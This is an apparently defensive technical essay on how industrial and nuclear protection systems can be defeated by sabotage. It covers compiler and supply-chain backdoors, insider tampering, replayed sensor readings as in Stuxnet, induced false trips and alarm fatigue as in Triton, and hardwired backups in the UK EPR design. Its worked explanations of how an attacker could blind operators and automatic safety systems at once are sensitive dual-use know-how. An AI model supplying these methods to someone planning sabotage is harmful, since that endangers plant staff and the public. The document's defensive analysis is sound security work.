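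A power plant relies on calculations to set the limits at which its channels act. If a corrupted program set these limits too high for both the main system and the backup, both could work as designed and still act too late. To catch the error, somebody would have to check the limits independently, such as with a simple hand calculation or against physical test data.

### Sabotaged updates and compilers

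The 2020 compromise of SolarWinds, a US company that makes network-monitoring software, is among the best-documented attacks through a supplier. The attackers broke into the system that turned the company's source code into finished products. According to CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped to investigate, a hidden program on that system swapped in an altered file whenever SolarWinds built its Orion product. SolarWinds then signed the result as genuine and sent it out as an ordinary update. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed it. In February 2021, the White House said that the attackers had then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

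The attackers could break into one supplier first and pick their victims later. The digital signature didn't help, because it confirms who released an update, not whether the build system was compromised. A similar attack could affect a main system and its backup from different companies if both companies used the same monitoring product, even if neither had bought anything from the other.

One defence is to build the program from the same source code on a second, separately managed machine and compare the results. This would expose tampering on one build machine, but not a malicious change in the source code or a corrupted compiler used on both machines.

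Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the compiler problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program, usually built by an earlier version of the same compiler. Thompson showed that a corrupted compiler could insert a backdoor into a login program and copy the corruption into every new version of itself. The attacker could then delete the malicious source code. Anyone who inspected the source code of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong, because the corruption would exist only in the compiler's machine instructions.

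David A. Wheeler's answer, which he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation, is diverse double-compiling. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built from its own source code by an identical copy of itself, the method works as follows:

1. An engineer uses a second, unrelated compiler to build the suspect compiler from its source code. The result should do the same job as the suspect compiler, although its machine instructions will differ.
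2. The engineer uses this new compiler to build the same source code again.
3. The engineer compares the second result with the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler matches its source code, the two files should be identical, bit for bit.

An attacker could escape detection only by also corrupting the second compiler in a compatible way. Wheeler tested the method on GCC, a widely used compiler, and on a small compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted.

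The method requires the source code, which makers of industrial controllers often keep secret, and builds that produce the same output each time. A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to check that source for malicious code. Within those limits, diversity works unusually well here because the second compiler never has to run the plant. It can be slow or produce inefficient code, as long as it is unlikely to contain the same corruption.

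### Breakers serviced together

Maintenance can undo the separation that engineers designed between channels. In January 1983, after a trip breaker failed to open at Salem Unit 2, technicians cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the undervoltage attachments on all of Unit 1's trip breakers. A Westinghouse representative supervised the work, according to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983). Both breakers operated properly on 20 February, but two days later they failed together for the first time.

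The plant had no written procedure for maintaining these breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since they were installed. Its work orders described the January job as unrelated to safety, so nobody from quality assurance had to review it. The work also departed from Westinghouse's latest recommendations, even though a Westinghouse representative was there.

The NRC thought that wear from frequent use was the most probable cause of the failures. Corrosion from improper lubrication in January was one of several possible contributors, so the evidence does not establish that the shared servicing disabled the breakers. But the crew serviced all of them by the same method within weeks, and a saboteur in that crew would have had access to both trip breakers under a single job.

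Written instructions can spread an error even further than a crew can. In January 1974, Westinghouse first told plants to lubricate the attachments and suggested a product whose oil base would tend to collect dirt. It withdrew the suggestion the next month, in a letter that the NRC attached to its 1983 bulletin. A plant that acted quickly on the first version could have put the wrong lubricant on every breaker it owned.

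Buying breakers from another manufacturer might not have removed the weakness. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 83-18* (1983) describes failures of the same undervoltage function in General Electric breakers at San Onofre, a plant in California.

### Tampering by insiders

Deliberate damage can look like poor maintenance. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 96-71* (1996) describes two plants where staff were slow to consider tampering. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, a routine check in July 1995 found a cooling-water valve shut when it should have been open. Somebody had cut the chain that secured it and put the lock back so that the damage was hard to see. Staff first assumed that a colleague had shut the valve by mistake. They took six days to conclude that they couldn't rule out tampering, and only then finished checking the other valves at both reactors.

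In May 1996, staff at the St. Lucie nuclear plant in Florida found two pressure-relief valves set to open at 55 per cent and 9 per cent above their design pressures. Both had broken seals. Plant staff thought poor maintenance was the more likely cause but could not rule out tampering, and nobody told the security department. In July, staff found that somebody had deliberately damaged 11 locks in areas containing vital equipment. They did not check the key-operated switches until August, when they found a glue-like substance in the locks of three switches (NRC, 1996).

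Both episodes show that an insider may have days or weeks to move from one channel to the next before anyone suspects malice. Neither proves that an insider could defeat a plant's main system and its backup, because the NRC does not report that either episode disabled a complete set of redundant equipment.

Reasoning about accidents also influenced the rules on insiders. In a staff paper, the NRC (1996) defended giving plants more time to compensate when a lock or an alarm was broken, but not when both were. It argued that random patrols would be enough for a time because of "the random nature of failures" and because an insider would find them hard to exploit. But an insider who can break a lock can also choose when it fails, so the argument is reasonable only for locks that break by themselves.

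### Separating the work

Staggered maintenance means servicing redundant channels at different times. If a crew works on the main system in January and the backup in March, the plant may discover a mistake made in January before the crew repeats it. The method is weaker against an insider, who can introduce a hidden fault in January, add another in March, and wait. Staggering still gives the plant two months to find the first fault, if somebody looks for it.

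Separate crews offer more protection because each technician has access to only one channel. An attacker would need to recruit someone in each crew or compromise someone or something that both crews rely on, such as a supervisor, a tool store or the computer system that issues work instructions. An attacker who can change a torque setting in the instructions does not need to touch the equipment. Separate crews also cost more, and each gets less practice on its equipment, which may lead to more ordinary mistakes. A small plant may not have enough specialists for two crews.

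Parts for different channels also need to be kept apart before they reach the plant. Gashi and colleagues suggest sending each channel's encryption chips by a different courier and through a different warehouse, so that an adversary cannot borrow a full set in transit and study it.

Independent tests after the work can catch both mistakes and sabotage. People who did not do the work should run them, with instruments that the maintenance crew did not use, and should measure both whether the equipment works and how well. At Salem, before the restart, the vendor tested the new undervoltage attachments 25 times, and each then had to pass ten more tests on its breaker and a timed test through the protection system. The NRC's consultants also measured the force needed to trip the breakers. Westinghouse said this should have been no more than 31 ounces when the breakers were new, but one of the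 six tested needed 38. Such a breaker might open in an ordinary test with almost no force to spare.

Software can be altered in a way that still passes every test, so testing alone may not reveal tampering. Inspectors can also compare the copy in each channel with a reference copy, using equipment that does not rely on the channel to report its own contents. If the maintenance crew also keeps the reference copy, one insider could change both, so a separate group should build and store it.

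## False readings that mislead operators and automatic systems together

Operators cannot look inside a running reactor, so they depend on instruments just as the automatic system does. At Salem, an operator used the manual switch to stop the reactor after the automatic trip had failed. If false readings had shown a healthy reactor, the operator would have had no reason to use it. A single false reading can therefore defeat both the automatic system and the manual backup, so the backup counts as diverse only if the operator has accurate information about the plant.

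### Where a reading splits

In a digital protection system, a pressure reading starts as an electrical signal from a sensor. Input electronics turn the signal into a number, which a processor compares with the trip limit before passing the result to the voting logic. The same processor may also send the number over a network to a screen in the control room. The effect of a false reading depends on whether an attacker introduces it before or after the paths to the voting logic and the screen separate.

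| Where the attacker falsifies the reading | Automatic system | Operator | What could still reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or its calibration | Misled | Misled | A second sensor, calibrated separately |
| Input electronics or processor, before the split | Misled | Misled | A display wired straight to the sensor |
| Trip logic, after the split | Misled | Sees the true reading | The operator |
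| Network or screen, after the split | Works | Misled | The automatic system |

Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control*, recommend starting a safety analysis with a map of how information flows between the redundant parts of a system. They want to find accidental common causes of failure, but the same map would show where one falsified reading misleads both operators and automatic systems.

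The NRC normally requires control-room displays that are independent of the digital system. Its reviewers also expect manual backup switches to connect downstream of any equipment that the system's failure could affect. Displays instead need a signal taken upstream of that equipment. But the review covers only design defects, so a simple analogue sensor that feeds both the protection system and a separate display might pass, even though tampering with it would give both false readings.

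### The valve lamp at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened as designed. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. The plant had installed a lamp in the control room after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, not its actual position. The operators believed the valve was shut. Water escaped for about two hours and 22 minutes before they closed a second valve on the same line, according to BTW Media's *Three Mile Island control room instrumentation accountability*.

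The lamp did not affect the automatic system, which correctly started the emergency pumps. But the water level in the pressuriser was high, so the operators feared the whole cooling circuit was filling up and cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The level in the pressuriser can rise even while the reactor is losing water. Leaving the pumps at full flow would have prevented the damage to the core. Misleading indications can therefore defeat an automatic system even if they do not affect it directly, if operators can overrule it.

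Other instruments contradicted the lamp. BTW Media lists hot drain pipes, rising radiation in the containment building, a sump filling with water and falling pressure in the reactor. The operators had to make sense of these readings while more than 100 alarms went off, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel.

The obvious design lesson is to measure the valve's actual position, or the flow through it, and to show this next to the valve's control. That is enough for an accident, because the other instruments still read correctly and somebody can eventually work out what happened. But an attacker could falsify this measurement too, along with any readings that would contradict it.

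### Recorded readings at Natanz

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, fed false readings to both operators and automatic systems at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriched uranium in centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attacks. The first targeted the plant's protection system, which isolated failing centrifuges and released excess gas pressure. The malware placed itself between the sensors and the plant's control program. It recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise.

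These false readings were meant to mislead the software alarms, the protection program and the operators watching the screens all at once. The protection program's commands no longer had any effect, but it kept running, so checking that it was running would not have revealed the problem.

As a second line of protection, each stage of centrifuges at Natanz also had its own small controller, which opened an exhaust valve if the pressure went too high. These controllers had a data link to the main one, and Langner assumes, with some uncertainty, that the malware used it to change their calibration so that any pressure looked normal. If so, the software had the same effect as a saboteur calibrating the controllers against a false reference gauge.

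The second attack changed the speed of the centrifuges without using the recording, though many accounts say it did. It suspended the plant's control program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating, and any screen that took its figures from there would have shown the last normal values. These would have looked right because the speed was normally constant. But at one point the attack slowed the machines from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120, and Langner thinks staff in the hall could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection.

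The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010 that directly affected at least 11 cascades, or groups of centrifuges. It is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did, because up to 10 per cent of these centrifuges failed each year anyway. This failure rate would also have made the damage look less suspicious to the operators.

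A valve-position sensor, which Three Mile Island lacked, would not have helped at Natanz if its signal had passed through the infected controller. To catch this kind of attack, operators need at least one measurement whose whole path, including calibration, avoids the equipment it is meant to check.

### How many false sensors a plant can tolerate

Adding honest sensors can expose false ones, and there is an exact rule for how many are needed. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, describe a plant by its state, x, which is a list of quantities such as pressures and temperatures. In the simplest version of the model:

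x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The matrix A gives how the state changes from one moment to the next, and C gives what the sensors should read. The last term, e, is the falsification, which is zero for an uncompromised sensor and can be any number for a compromised one. The attacker controls up to s sensors, and nobody else knows which. The set stays the same throughout, which is a reasonable assumption if taking over another sensor takes much longer than the calculation.

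The true state can be recovered if it would remain determinable after removing any 2s of the sensors, and not otherwise. In symbols, let z be the difference between two possible states. Then for every z other than zero:

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2s

Here, "supp" means the set of sensors whose readings would differ between the two states at that moment. The left side counts the sensors whose readings would differ in at least one of the T measurements.

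The limit is 2s rather than s because an attacker can make a dangerous state look safe or a safe state look dangerous. Suppose only two sensors distinguish the two states, and the attacker controls one of them. If one reads "safe" and the other reads "dangerous", the readings alone don't show which is false. With three such sensors, the two correct ones will always outnumber the false one.

Suppose five sensors measure the same pressure. Any change in pressure should alter all five readings, so the condition is 5 > 2s, and the plant can tolerate two false sensors. If the real pressure is 2,400 pounds per square inch and the attacker makes two sensors read 2,250, the other three still show the correct pressure. If the attacker makes three sensors read 2,250, no calculation can distinguish the attack from a real pressure of 2,250 with two sensors reading falsely high, because the five readings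 are the same in both cases.

This model leaves out the small disagreements between real sensors, but the median of the five readings handles them well. If the three genuine readings are 2,395, 2,400 and 2,410, the median will stay between 2,395 and 2,410 whatever the two false readings are.

Four sensors can tolerate only one false reading by this rule. Yet the two-out-of-four vote in the Westinghouse design would still trip the reactor when pressure is too high, even if two of the four sensors read falsely low, because it only requires two readings above the limit. The drawback is that two falsely high readings would trip a healthy reactor. An operator who has to decide what is really happening needs more correct readings than the vote needs to trip the reactor.

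Detecting a false reading is also easier than correcting it. An attacker who wants to hide a dangerous pressure from someone who checks all five sensors must falsify every one, because a single accurate reading would disagree with the others. If the plant has a safe state, the operator can shut it down without working out which sensor is right, although this gives an attacker an easy way to cause shutdowns.

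### Limits of the rule

Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all systems of this mathematical form can tolerate false readings from fewer than half of their sensors, given enough measurements. The sensors do not all have to measure the same thing, because the model links their readings. But a real plant can easily be an exception. If only two gauges respond to the level in an isolated tank, one false gauge is enough to hide the true level, even if the plant has a thousand other sensors.

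Fawzi and colleagues prove that no automatic controller, however sophisticated, can keep the plant stable despite a given number of false sensors unless the plant's true state can be worked out from the readings it receives.

The rule is hard to apply to a large plant. Finding out how many false sensors a system can tolerate may require checking every possible group of sensors, and 30 sensors form more than a billion groups. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings can also take impractically long. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method, but it may tolerate fewer false sensors. The calculation also needs an accurate linear model of the plant, which may not be available for a reactor during an accident.

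The most important assumption is the value of s. The model makes no distinction between a false sensor and a working sensor whose message is falsified. If five sensors send their readings through one processor, an attacker who controls that processor controls all five, and the rule gives no protection.

### Physical balances and local gauges

Operators can also check readings against the laws of physics. If 50 kilograms of water flow into a tank every second and 40 flow out, the tank should gain 600 kilograms a minute. If the level gauge shows no change, at least one reading is false or the tank is leaking. At Three Mile Island, the water missing from the reactor was collecting in the sump, so such a check would have pointed towards the open valve.

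A balance has some tolerance, which an attacker can exploit. If each flow meter in the example can be wrong by 1 per cent, the two errors could add up to 0.9 kilograms a second. A hidden leak of half a kilogram a second would fit within that margin and drain 1.8 tonnes an hour from the tank.

The check also fails if the attacker controls every reading in the balance. A recording is particularly hard to catch with this check, because its values all came from the real plant and are consistent with each other. The operator could expose a simple recording by making a small change, such as slowing a pump, and watching whether the other readings respond. But an attacker with a good simulation of the plant could fake the response.

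Local gauges avoid some of these problems because the pressure in a pipe can move a dial directly, without a processor or network. However, the dial may share a small connecting pipe with the electronic sensor, and blocking that pipe would freeze both readings. Technicians may also have calibrated both instruments against the same reference. Radiation or steam may keep people away from the dial during an accident, which is why the NRC asks whether operators could reach equipment outside the control room when they need it.

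Somebody also has to think to check the dial. Routine rounds solve this because technicians compare the dial with the screen whether or not they suspect anything, but rounds can miss a short attack. Stuxnet's speed changes happened about once a month and lasted 15 or 50 minutes. A single gauge reading at a random time on the day of a 50-minute attack would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of catching it. A simple recorder attached to an independent sensor would do better, provided somebody reads the record.

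### Whether operators notice

Staff usually know when a display stops working. *On the Recent Research Advancements of Cyber Security of Nuclear Power Plants* (Li and Liu, 2018) describes how a computer worm cut staff off from a safety display at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant, for almost five hours in 2003, while the reactor was idle. In 2017, a cyber attack disabled the radiation monitors at Chernobyl, and workers measured the radiation with hand-held counters instead. They knew to fetch the counters because the monitors had visibly failed, and would have had no reason to if the monitors had still looked normal.

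Li and Liu also describe a proposal by Horowitz and Pierce to detect altered displays automatically by combining diverse equipment with a model of how the plant should behave. They report no trial with human operators, so their review gives no evidence of how often operators would notice a false display without such help.

Three Mile Island is discouraging because the operators missed a stuck valve for more than two hours, although several instruments correctly pointed to it. But their training had not prepared them for this situation, and their simulator could not reproduce the conditions of the accident. Better-trained crews might do better, and this would be fairly easy to test on a simulator. The crews would have to be unaware that the displays might be false, because operators told to expect a trick will check readings they would normally trust.

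## How safe shutdown and alarms can be turned against a plant

An attacker who can hide dangerous conditions at a plant may also be able to fake them. Most protection systems are fail-safe, meaning they move the plant towards a safe state when something goes wrong, including when a sensor or power supply fails. Designers accept some false trips to make the system less likely to miss a real emergency. This works well while false trips are rare, but an attacker can make them frequent.

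### Why false trips are easy to cause

Suppose a plant has n channels and trips when at least k of them signal a trip. An attacker must compromise k channels to cause a false trip and n − k + 1 to block a real one.

| Voting rule | Channels needed to cause a false trip | Channels needed to block a real trip |
|---|---|---|
| One out of two | 1 | 2 |
| Two out of three | 2 | 2 |
| Two out of four | 2 | 3 |
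| Three out of four | 3 | 2 |

The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so with a fixed number of channels, a voting rule that makes one attack harder makes the other easier. Adding channels can make both harder, but only if the attacker has to take over each one separately.

A diverse backup that can shut down the plant by itself gives an attacker another way to cause a shutdown. In the earlier example, buying the main system and the backup from two suppliers instead of one cuts the risk of a blocked shutdown from 20 to 4 per cent, but raises the chance that an attacker can cause a shutdown from 20 to 36 per cent.

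### What a false trip costs

The most obvious cost of a shutdown is lost output. In August 2014, an air supply unit failed at Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia, and forced part of it to shut down. The unit was running again the same day, but the company expected the disruption to cut its quarterly profit by about $8 million, according to *Saudi Arabia's Petro Rabigh forced to shut ops at petchem complex* (Suratman, 2014). A deliberate trip could be just as expensive as this accident.

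A trip also strains pipes and valves, because temperatures and pressures change quickly. Every false trip creates work for other safety systems too, because the reactor still produces heat from radioactive decay after the control rods drop and must be cooled.

A false trip can also disable backup equipment. NOPSEMA's *Notifiable incident*, a record from Australia's offshore energy regulator, describes a facility that lost both emergency generators for nearly four hours in 2018. A disconnected wire, linked to cabling work nearby, had sent a false trip signal. Main power stayed on, so nothing was disrupted, but the facility would have had no emergency generator if main power had failed.

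False trips can also lead staff to switch off protection they no longer trust. In 2017, vibration alarms were tripping equipment on the Ichthys Venturer, an offshore production vessel, and the vendor advised the operator, INPEX, to inhibit them. The vendor said that similar systems did not use these alarms and that the vibration did not affect performance. INPEX had not followed the advice when it reported the incident, according to NOPSEMA (2021). The advice may have been sound, but an attacker could try to get an alarm inhibited by triggering it repeatedly.

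Mike Williams, chief electronics technician on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, described a similar decision to the inquiry into the rig's 2010 explosion. He testified that the general alarm was inhibited because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. The sensors still reported to a control panel, but somebody had to sound the general alarm by hand.

### Two trips at Petro Rabigh

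Investigators later traced two shutdowns at the Petro Rabigh complex in 2017 to Triton, malware that hackers had put into its safety controllers. E&E News reports that one controller shut down part of the complex on a Saturday in June for no clear reason. Specialists from Schneider Electric, which made the controller, tested it on site and then in a laboratory, but found nothing very unusual.

Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the later shutdown, told CyberScoop that the June investigation covered mechanical and engineering causes but not cybersecurity. It concluded that the equipment had malfunctioned, and the plant restarted.

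On 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems tripped. Control room engineers saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time, investigators searched more widely and noticed unusual communications between the office network and the workstations that ran the plant. At first they could not rule out an insider, but they soon found Triton. It had affected six controllers, compared with one in June. Gutmanis said each outage lasted about a week.

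The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the hackers designed Triton to stop the safety systems from working while they appeared normal, and that the malware caused a fault that led to two automatic shutdowns. The shutdowns were therefore probably a side effect, so Triton is not an example of an attacker deliberately triggering false shutdowns to do harm. It is better evidence of how easily staff can mistake an attack for a broken part.

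The June diagnosis was understandable, because most unexplained trips probably are equipment faults. However, the restart gave the hackers about two more months in a running plant whose owner did not know they were there.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Experiments suggest that false alarms make people less likely to respond to real ones. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true. The others tended to respond to all of the alarms or none.

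An attacker could exploit this by adding false alarms, without changing how the alarm responds to real emergencies. Suppose an alarm sounds four times a year and three of those alarms are true. If an attacker adds eight false alarms, the share that are true falls from 75 to 25 per cent. People who behaved like most of the students would then respond to about a quarter of the alarms, and would probably miss some of the real ones.

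*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested whether people do better if they can check an alarm. Across four experiments, 256 participants did other work in a simulated chemical-plant control room while an alarm system flagged faulty products. The share of true alarms ranged from 10 to 90 per cent.

In the first experiment, the 56 participants could not check whether an alarm was true. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten alarms. This made sense because the rules penalised a missed fault and an unnecessary response equally. At a real plant, missing an emergency would usually be far worse than responding unnecessarily.

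In the second experiment, 80 other participants could check each alarm against accurate data, which took about eight seconds. Checking was the most common response even when 90 per cent of the alarms were false, and participants in that group made the right decision on 98 per cent of alarms. The main drawback was that they got less of their other work done. Increasing the checking time to about 14 seconds in the third experiment made little difference.

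Adding another task in the fourth experiment led participants to ignore most alarms when only 10 per cent were true, although they still usually checked when 30 per cent were true. An attacker could therefore make operators check fewer alarms by keeping them busy, for instance by setting off many alarms at once. During the Three Mile Island accident, which was not an attack, operators faced more than 100 alarms.

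The participants were mostly students working for small payments, and they saw several alarms a minute. Trained operators might take alarms more seriously, so the exact percentages may not apply to a real control room.

### How nuclear guidance treats false actuations

The NRC treats a spurious actuation as an initiating event, the possible start of an accident. If a software defect could open a relief valve on a healthy reactor, the applicant must rule out the failure, fully counter its effects, or show that the plant would stay within the limits in its safety report. This analysis also helps against attackers, because an open valve has the same physical effect whether a bug or an intruder opened it.

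But the analysis considers one event at a time, and an attacker can repeat a false trip or choose when it happens. Suppose a plant has one false trip a year, and cooling fails after one trip in 100,000. An attacker who causes ten trips a year raises the yearly risk of cooling failure to about one in 10,000. If the attacker instead waits until a cooling pump is out for repair, when the chance of failure is one in 1,000, a single trip is as risky as 100 trips at ordinary times.

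The NRC's guidance also covers faults in the alarm displays that can stop operators from acting. An analyst can either assume that the operators fail to act or recalculate their chance of making a mistake. The guidance doesn't directly cover operators who have stopped believing alarms that still work. That distrust could continue after technicians had fixed the fault.

Another rule gives safety commands priority when different systems share equipment. This prevents an ordinary control command from overriding a real trip, but it also gives priority to any false safety command an intruder can send.

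### Testing the remedies

Limiting how many channels staff can bypass is probably the simplest remedy. In a two-out-of-four system, bypassing one channel leaves a two-out-of-three vote, so an attacker needs to compromise two channels instead of three to block a trip. Bypassing a second leaves a two-out-of-two vote, so one compromised channel can block a trip. The limit should also stop staff from bypassing parts of the main system and the backup at the same time.

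Technicians can instead set a faulty channel to call for a trip permanently. The plant then trips if any of the other three channels calls for it, so an attacker must control all three to block a trip but only one to cause a false trip. This is safer if a missed trip is the greater danger, though it could make false trips more frequent.

Time limits stop a temporary bypass from becoming permanent, but an attacker could keep provoking new bypasses. Ten bypasses of eight hours each leave the plant exposed for as long as one of 80 hours. A limit on total bypass time would prevent this, but if the plant has to shut down when it reaches that limit, the attacker can still cause a shutdown.

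The most important lesson from Triton is that staff should consider malice before they restart after an unexplained trip. According to Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery* (2018), Schneider Electric's procedure starts with disconnecting the affected equipment from the network but leaving it on, because switching it off could destroy evidence. Investigators then compare the equipment's software with a clean copy. This check might have exposed the malware in June, although it is unclear from the published accounts whether enough evidence remained.

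Checking every trip this thoroughly would be expensive and lengthen the outages that an attacker can cause. Suppose one unexplained trip in 100 is an attack, and a check that reliably finds attacks costs $1 million in extra lost output. The check is worthwhile if missing an attack would cost more than $100 million on average. An explosion at a refinery could easily cost that much, but many smaller plants have less at stake. They could save the full check for trips that engineers cannot explain and for repeated trips with the same supposed cause.

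The investigation also has to extend beyond the equipment that tripped. At Petro Rabigh, replacing the affected controllers would not have removed the hackers, because they had also penetrated the corporate network. When staff changed passwords and added login codes, the hackers found a way to intercept the codes.

The second alarm experiment suggests that independent sensors can help operators judge whether an alarm is real. However, the data in that experiment were always correct, whereas an attacker might falsify both the alarm and the reading used to check it. If a second sensor must agree before an automatic trip, an attacker could also block the trip by holding that sensor at a normal value. Using the extra sensor to inform operators and investigators is safer than making the trip depend on it.

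Manzey and colleagues suggest giving operators binding orders to respond to every alarm where they can't check alarms and a missed emergency would be very serious. This would prevent false alarms from making operators complacent, but it would also let an attacker control what they do. If the required response is to shut down the plant, each false alarm causes a false trip.

### Is fail-safe design a mistake?

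Triton is strong evidence against designing a protection system to keep the plant running when the plant's safety is uncertain, even though shutting down gives attackers an easy target. Andrew Kling of Schneider Electric says in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* that the hackers probably did not intend a shutdown, and that the malware would probably have gone unnoticed if the plant had not tripped. A system designed to keep running could have left them in control of the safety equipment until they chose to use it. At Petro Rabigh, that could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas, far worse than two weeks of lost production.

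An unwanted trip is also visible, so staff have a chance to investigate and fix its cause, whereas a blocked trip may remain hidden until the plant needs to shut down. For a plant that is safe when stopped, it therefore makes sense to keep the fail-safe default and make unwanted trips less damaging, for example with spare cooling capacity and careful checks before restart.

The argument is weaker where stopping is dangerous, as it can be at a waterworks. The emergency generators in the NOPSEMA case were useless once they had tripped. The NRC notes that some components have more than one safe state. A valve may need to open to let cooling water through in one accident and close to contain radioactivity in another. Designers have to decide which failure of such equipment would do more harm in each situation, and an attacker may try to create the situation in which the default is wrong.

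## Backups without software and one-way data links

At Petro Rabigh, the hackers put malware into the safety controllers. They could not have done this to a backup built from relays, because relays have no program to alter. A plant can also make every link between its safety equipment and other networks one-way, so that data can leave the equipment but not enter it. Each measure rules out some attacks completely, but neither stops an attacker who has physical access or who controls something the main system and the backup share.

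### What fixed circuits prevent

A relay is a switch that opens or closes when current flows through a coil. Engineers build logic by wiring relays together. Two contacts in series pass current only if both are closed, and two in parallel pass it if either is. Changing the logic means changing the wiring, which nobody can do over a network. Relays also have no software updates for an attacker to corrupt.

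Fixed circuits also leave less room for hidden functions. A circuit with ten on/off inputs and no memory has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible input combinations. At one per second, a technician can test them all in about 17 minutes. A controller with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible internal states, far more than anyone could test.

Someone standing at the cabinet can still bridge a contact with a piece of wire. A technician can change the pressure at which a circuit acts without changing how the wiring looks. A supplier can deliver relays that stick. The instrument that tests the circuit may be digital, so an attacker who altered it could make a faulty circuit appear to pass.

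Some parts that look simple contain processors. In its *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asked the designers of a new reactor how they would justify using "smart devices", components with computer technology inside. A buyer who wants a backup without software therefore has to check every sensor, timer and power supply in it.

### Who can change the logic

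Between relays and ordinary computers are several technologies that people sometimes group together as "hardware". They differ in how an attacker could change them.

| Technology | How someone changes the logic | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Relays | Rewire the cabinet | Someone at the cabinet |
| Fixed solid-state logic | Replace circuit boards or chips | Someone at the cabinet, or a parts supplier |
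| Write-once gate array | Replace the chip, or corrupt the design before programming | The same people, or someone who controls the design tools |
| Rewritable gate array | Load a new configuration | The same people, or anyone who can reach the programming port |
| Processor with software | Load new software or alter its memory | The same people, or an intruder on a connected network |

A field-programmable gate array runs no software if engineers configure it only as fixed logic. But they usually describe that logic in a programming-like language, and a design tool turns the description into circuits. A corrupted tool could insert a hidden function, much as Thompson's corrupted compiler did. The NRC counts such logic as software in its guidance on common-cause failure. Treating it as software also makes sense for attacks on the design, although a write-once chip is much closer to fixed logic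 after installation.

### The UK EPR's hardwired backup

The UK EPR is a pressurised water reactor that the French companies EDF and AREVA submitted for British approval. Its original design relied on two computer platforms to protect the reactor. The designers claimed that the main one would fail only once in 100,000 demands and the other once in 10,000. The Office for Nuclear Regulation thought these claims would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate", and noted that the same company had originally developed both platforms. When EDF and AREVA tried more modest reliability claims, the estimated risk approached or exceeded the regulator's basic safety levels.

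In response, the designers added a backup without computers, the Non-Computerised Safety System, and lowered their claims for the two platforms.

| System | Original claim (failures per demand) | Revised claim (failures per demand) |
|---|---|---|
| Main computer platform | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second computer platform | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Hardwired backup | none | 1 in 1,000 |

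If all the systems could respond to the same emergency and failed independently, multiplying the failure probabilities in each column would give one failure in a billion demands. The hardwired backup therefore made up for the reliability that could no longer be claimed for the computers. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* says that the backup's purpose was to reach a reliability target, not to provide diversity for its own sake, and neither reason concerned attackers.

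*GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), a later review by the Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives another reason for having the backup. It reports that the designers' own analysis found some of the same hardware and software components in both computer platforms. The designers proposed replacing or avoiding these components.

The backup has four divisions, each with its own electrical supply. It can trip the reactor and start some other safety equipment automatically, and operators can also command it by hand. It is meant to bring the plant to a stable state after a total loss of the computers and keep it there until the computers recover.

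However, it is not completely separate from them. Its sensor signals first pass through conditioning equipment that also serves the protection system, and some of that equipment uses computer technology. The regulator warned in 2011 that this could cause systems claimed to be diverse to fail together, and the designers later proposed diverse conditioning equipment.

The backup also receives a "life signal" from one of the computer systems, and EDF Energy says this status is used to allow a change in the backup's mode. That is sensible if a failed computer goes silent, but an attacker might keep the signal running while the computer sends harmful commands. If operators could not switch modes while the computers appeared healthy, the attacker could lock them out of part of the backup. A manual override that ignores the signal would prevent this.

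The backup is also designed to need power to send its final trip command, which helps to avoid false trips but makes missed ones more likely. It therefore has two power supplies. An attacker who cut both could disable the backup without shutting down the reactor. In the older Westinghouse protection system, losing power would tend to drop the rods.

### The last step that both systems share

The main system and the backup act on the same plant, so their command paths eventually meet. A valve's motor, for example, may receive commands from the ordinary control system, the protection system and the backup. If the commands conflict, priority logic determines which one takes effect.

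EDF and AREVA planned to build the UK EPR's priority logic from conventional parts such as relays and contactors (heavy-duty relays). The Office for Nuclear Regulation considered the logic's correct operation to have "very high nuclear safety significance" and wanted evidence that a shared fault would not disable it. By 2013, the designers had ruled out a more complex priority module and proposed diverse modules for the actuators, the devices that move equipment such as valves.

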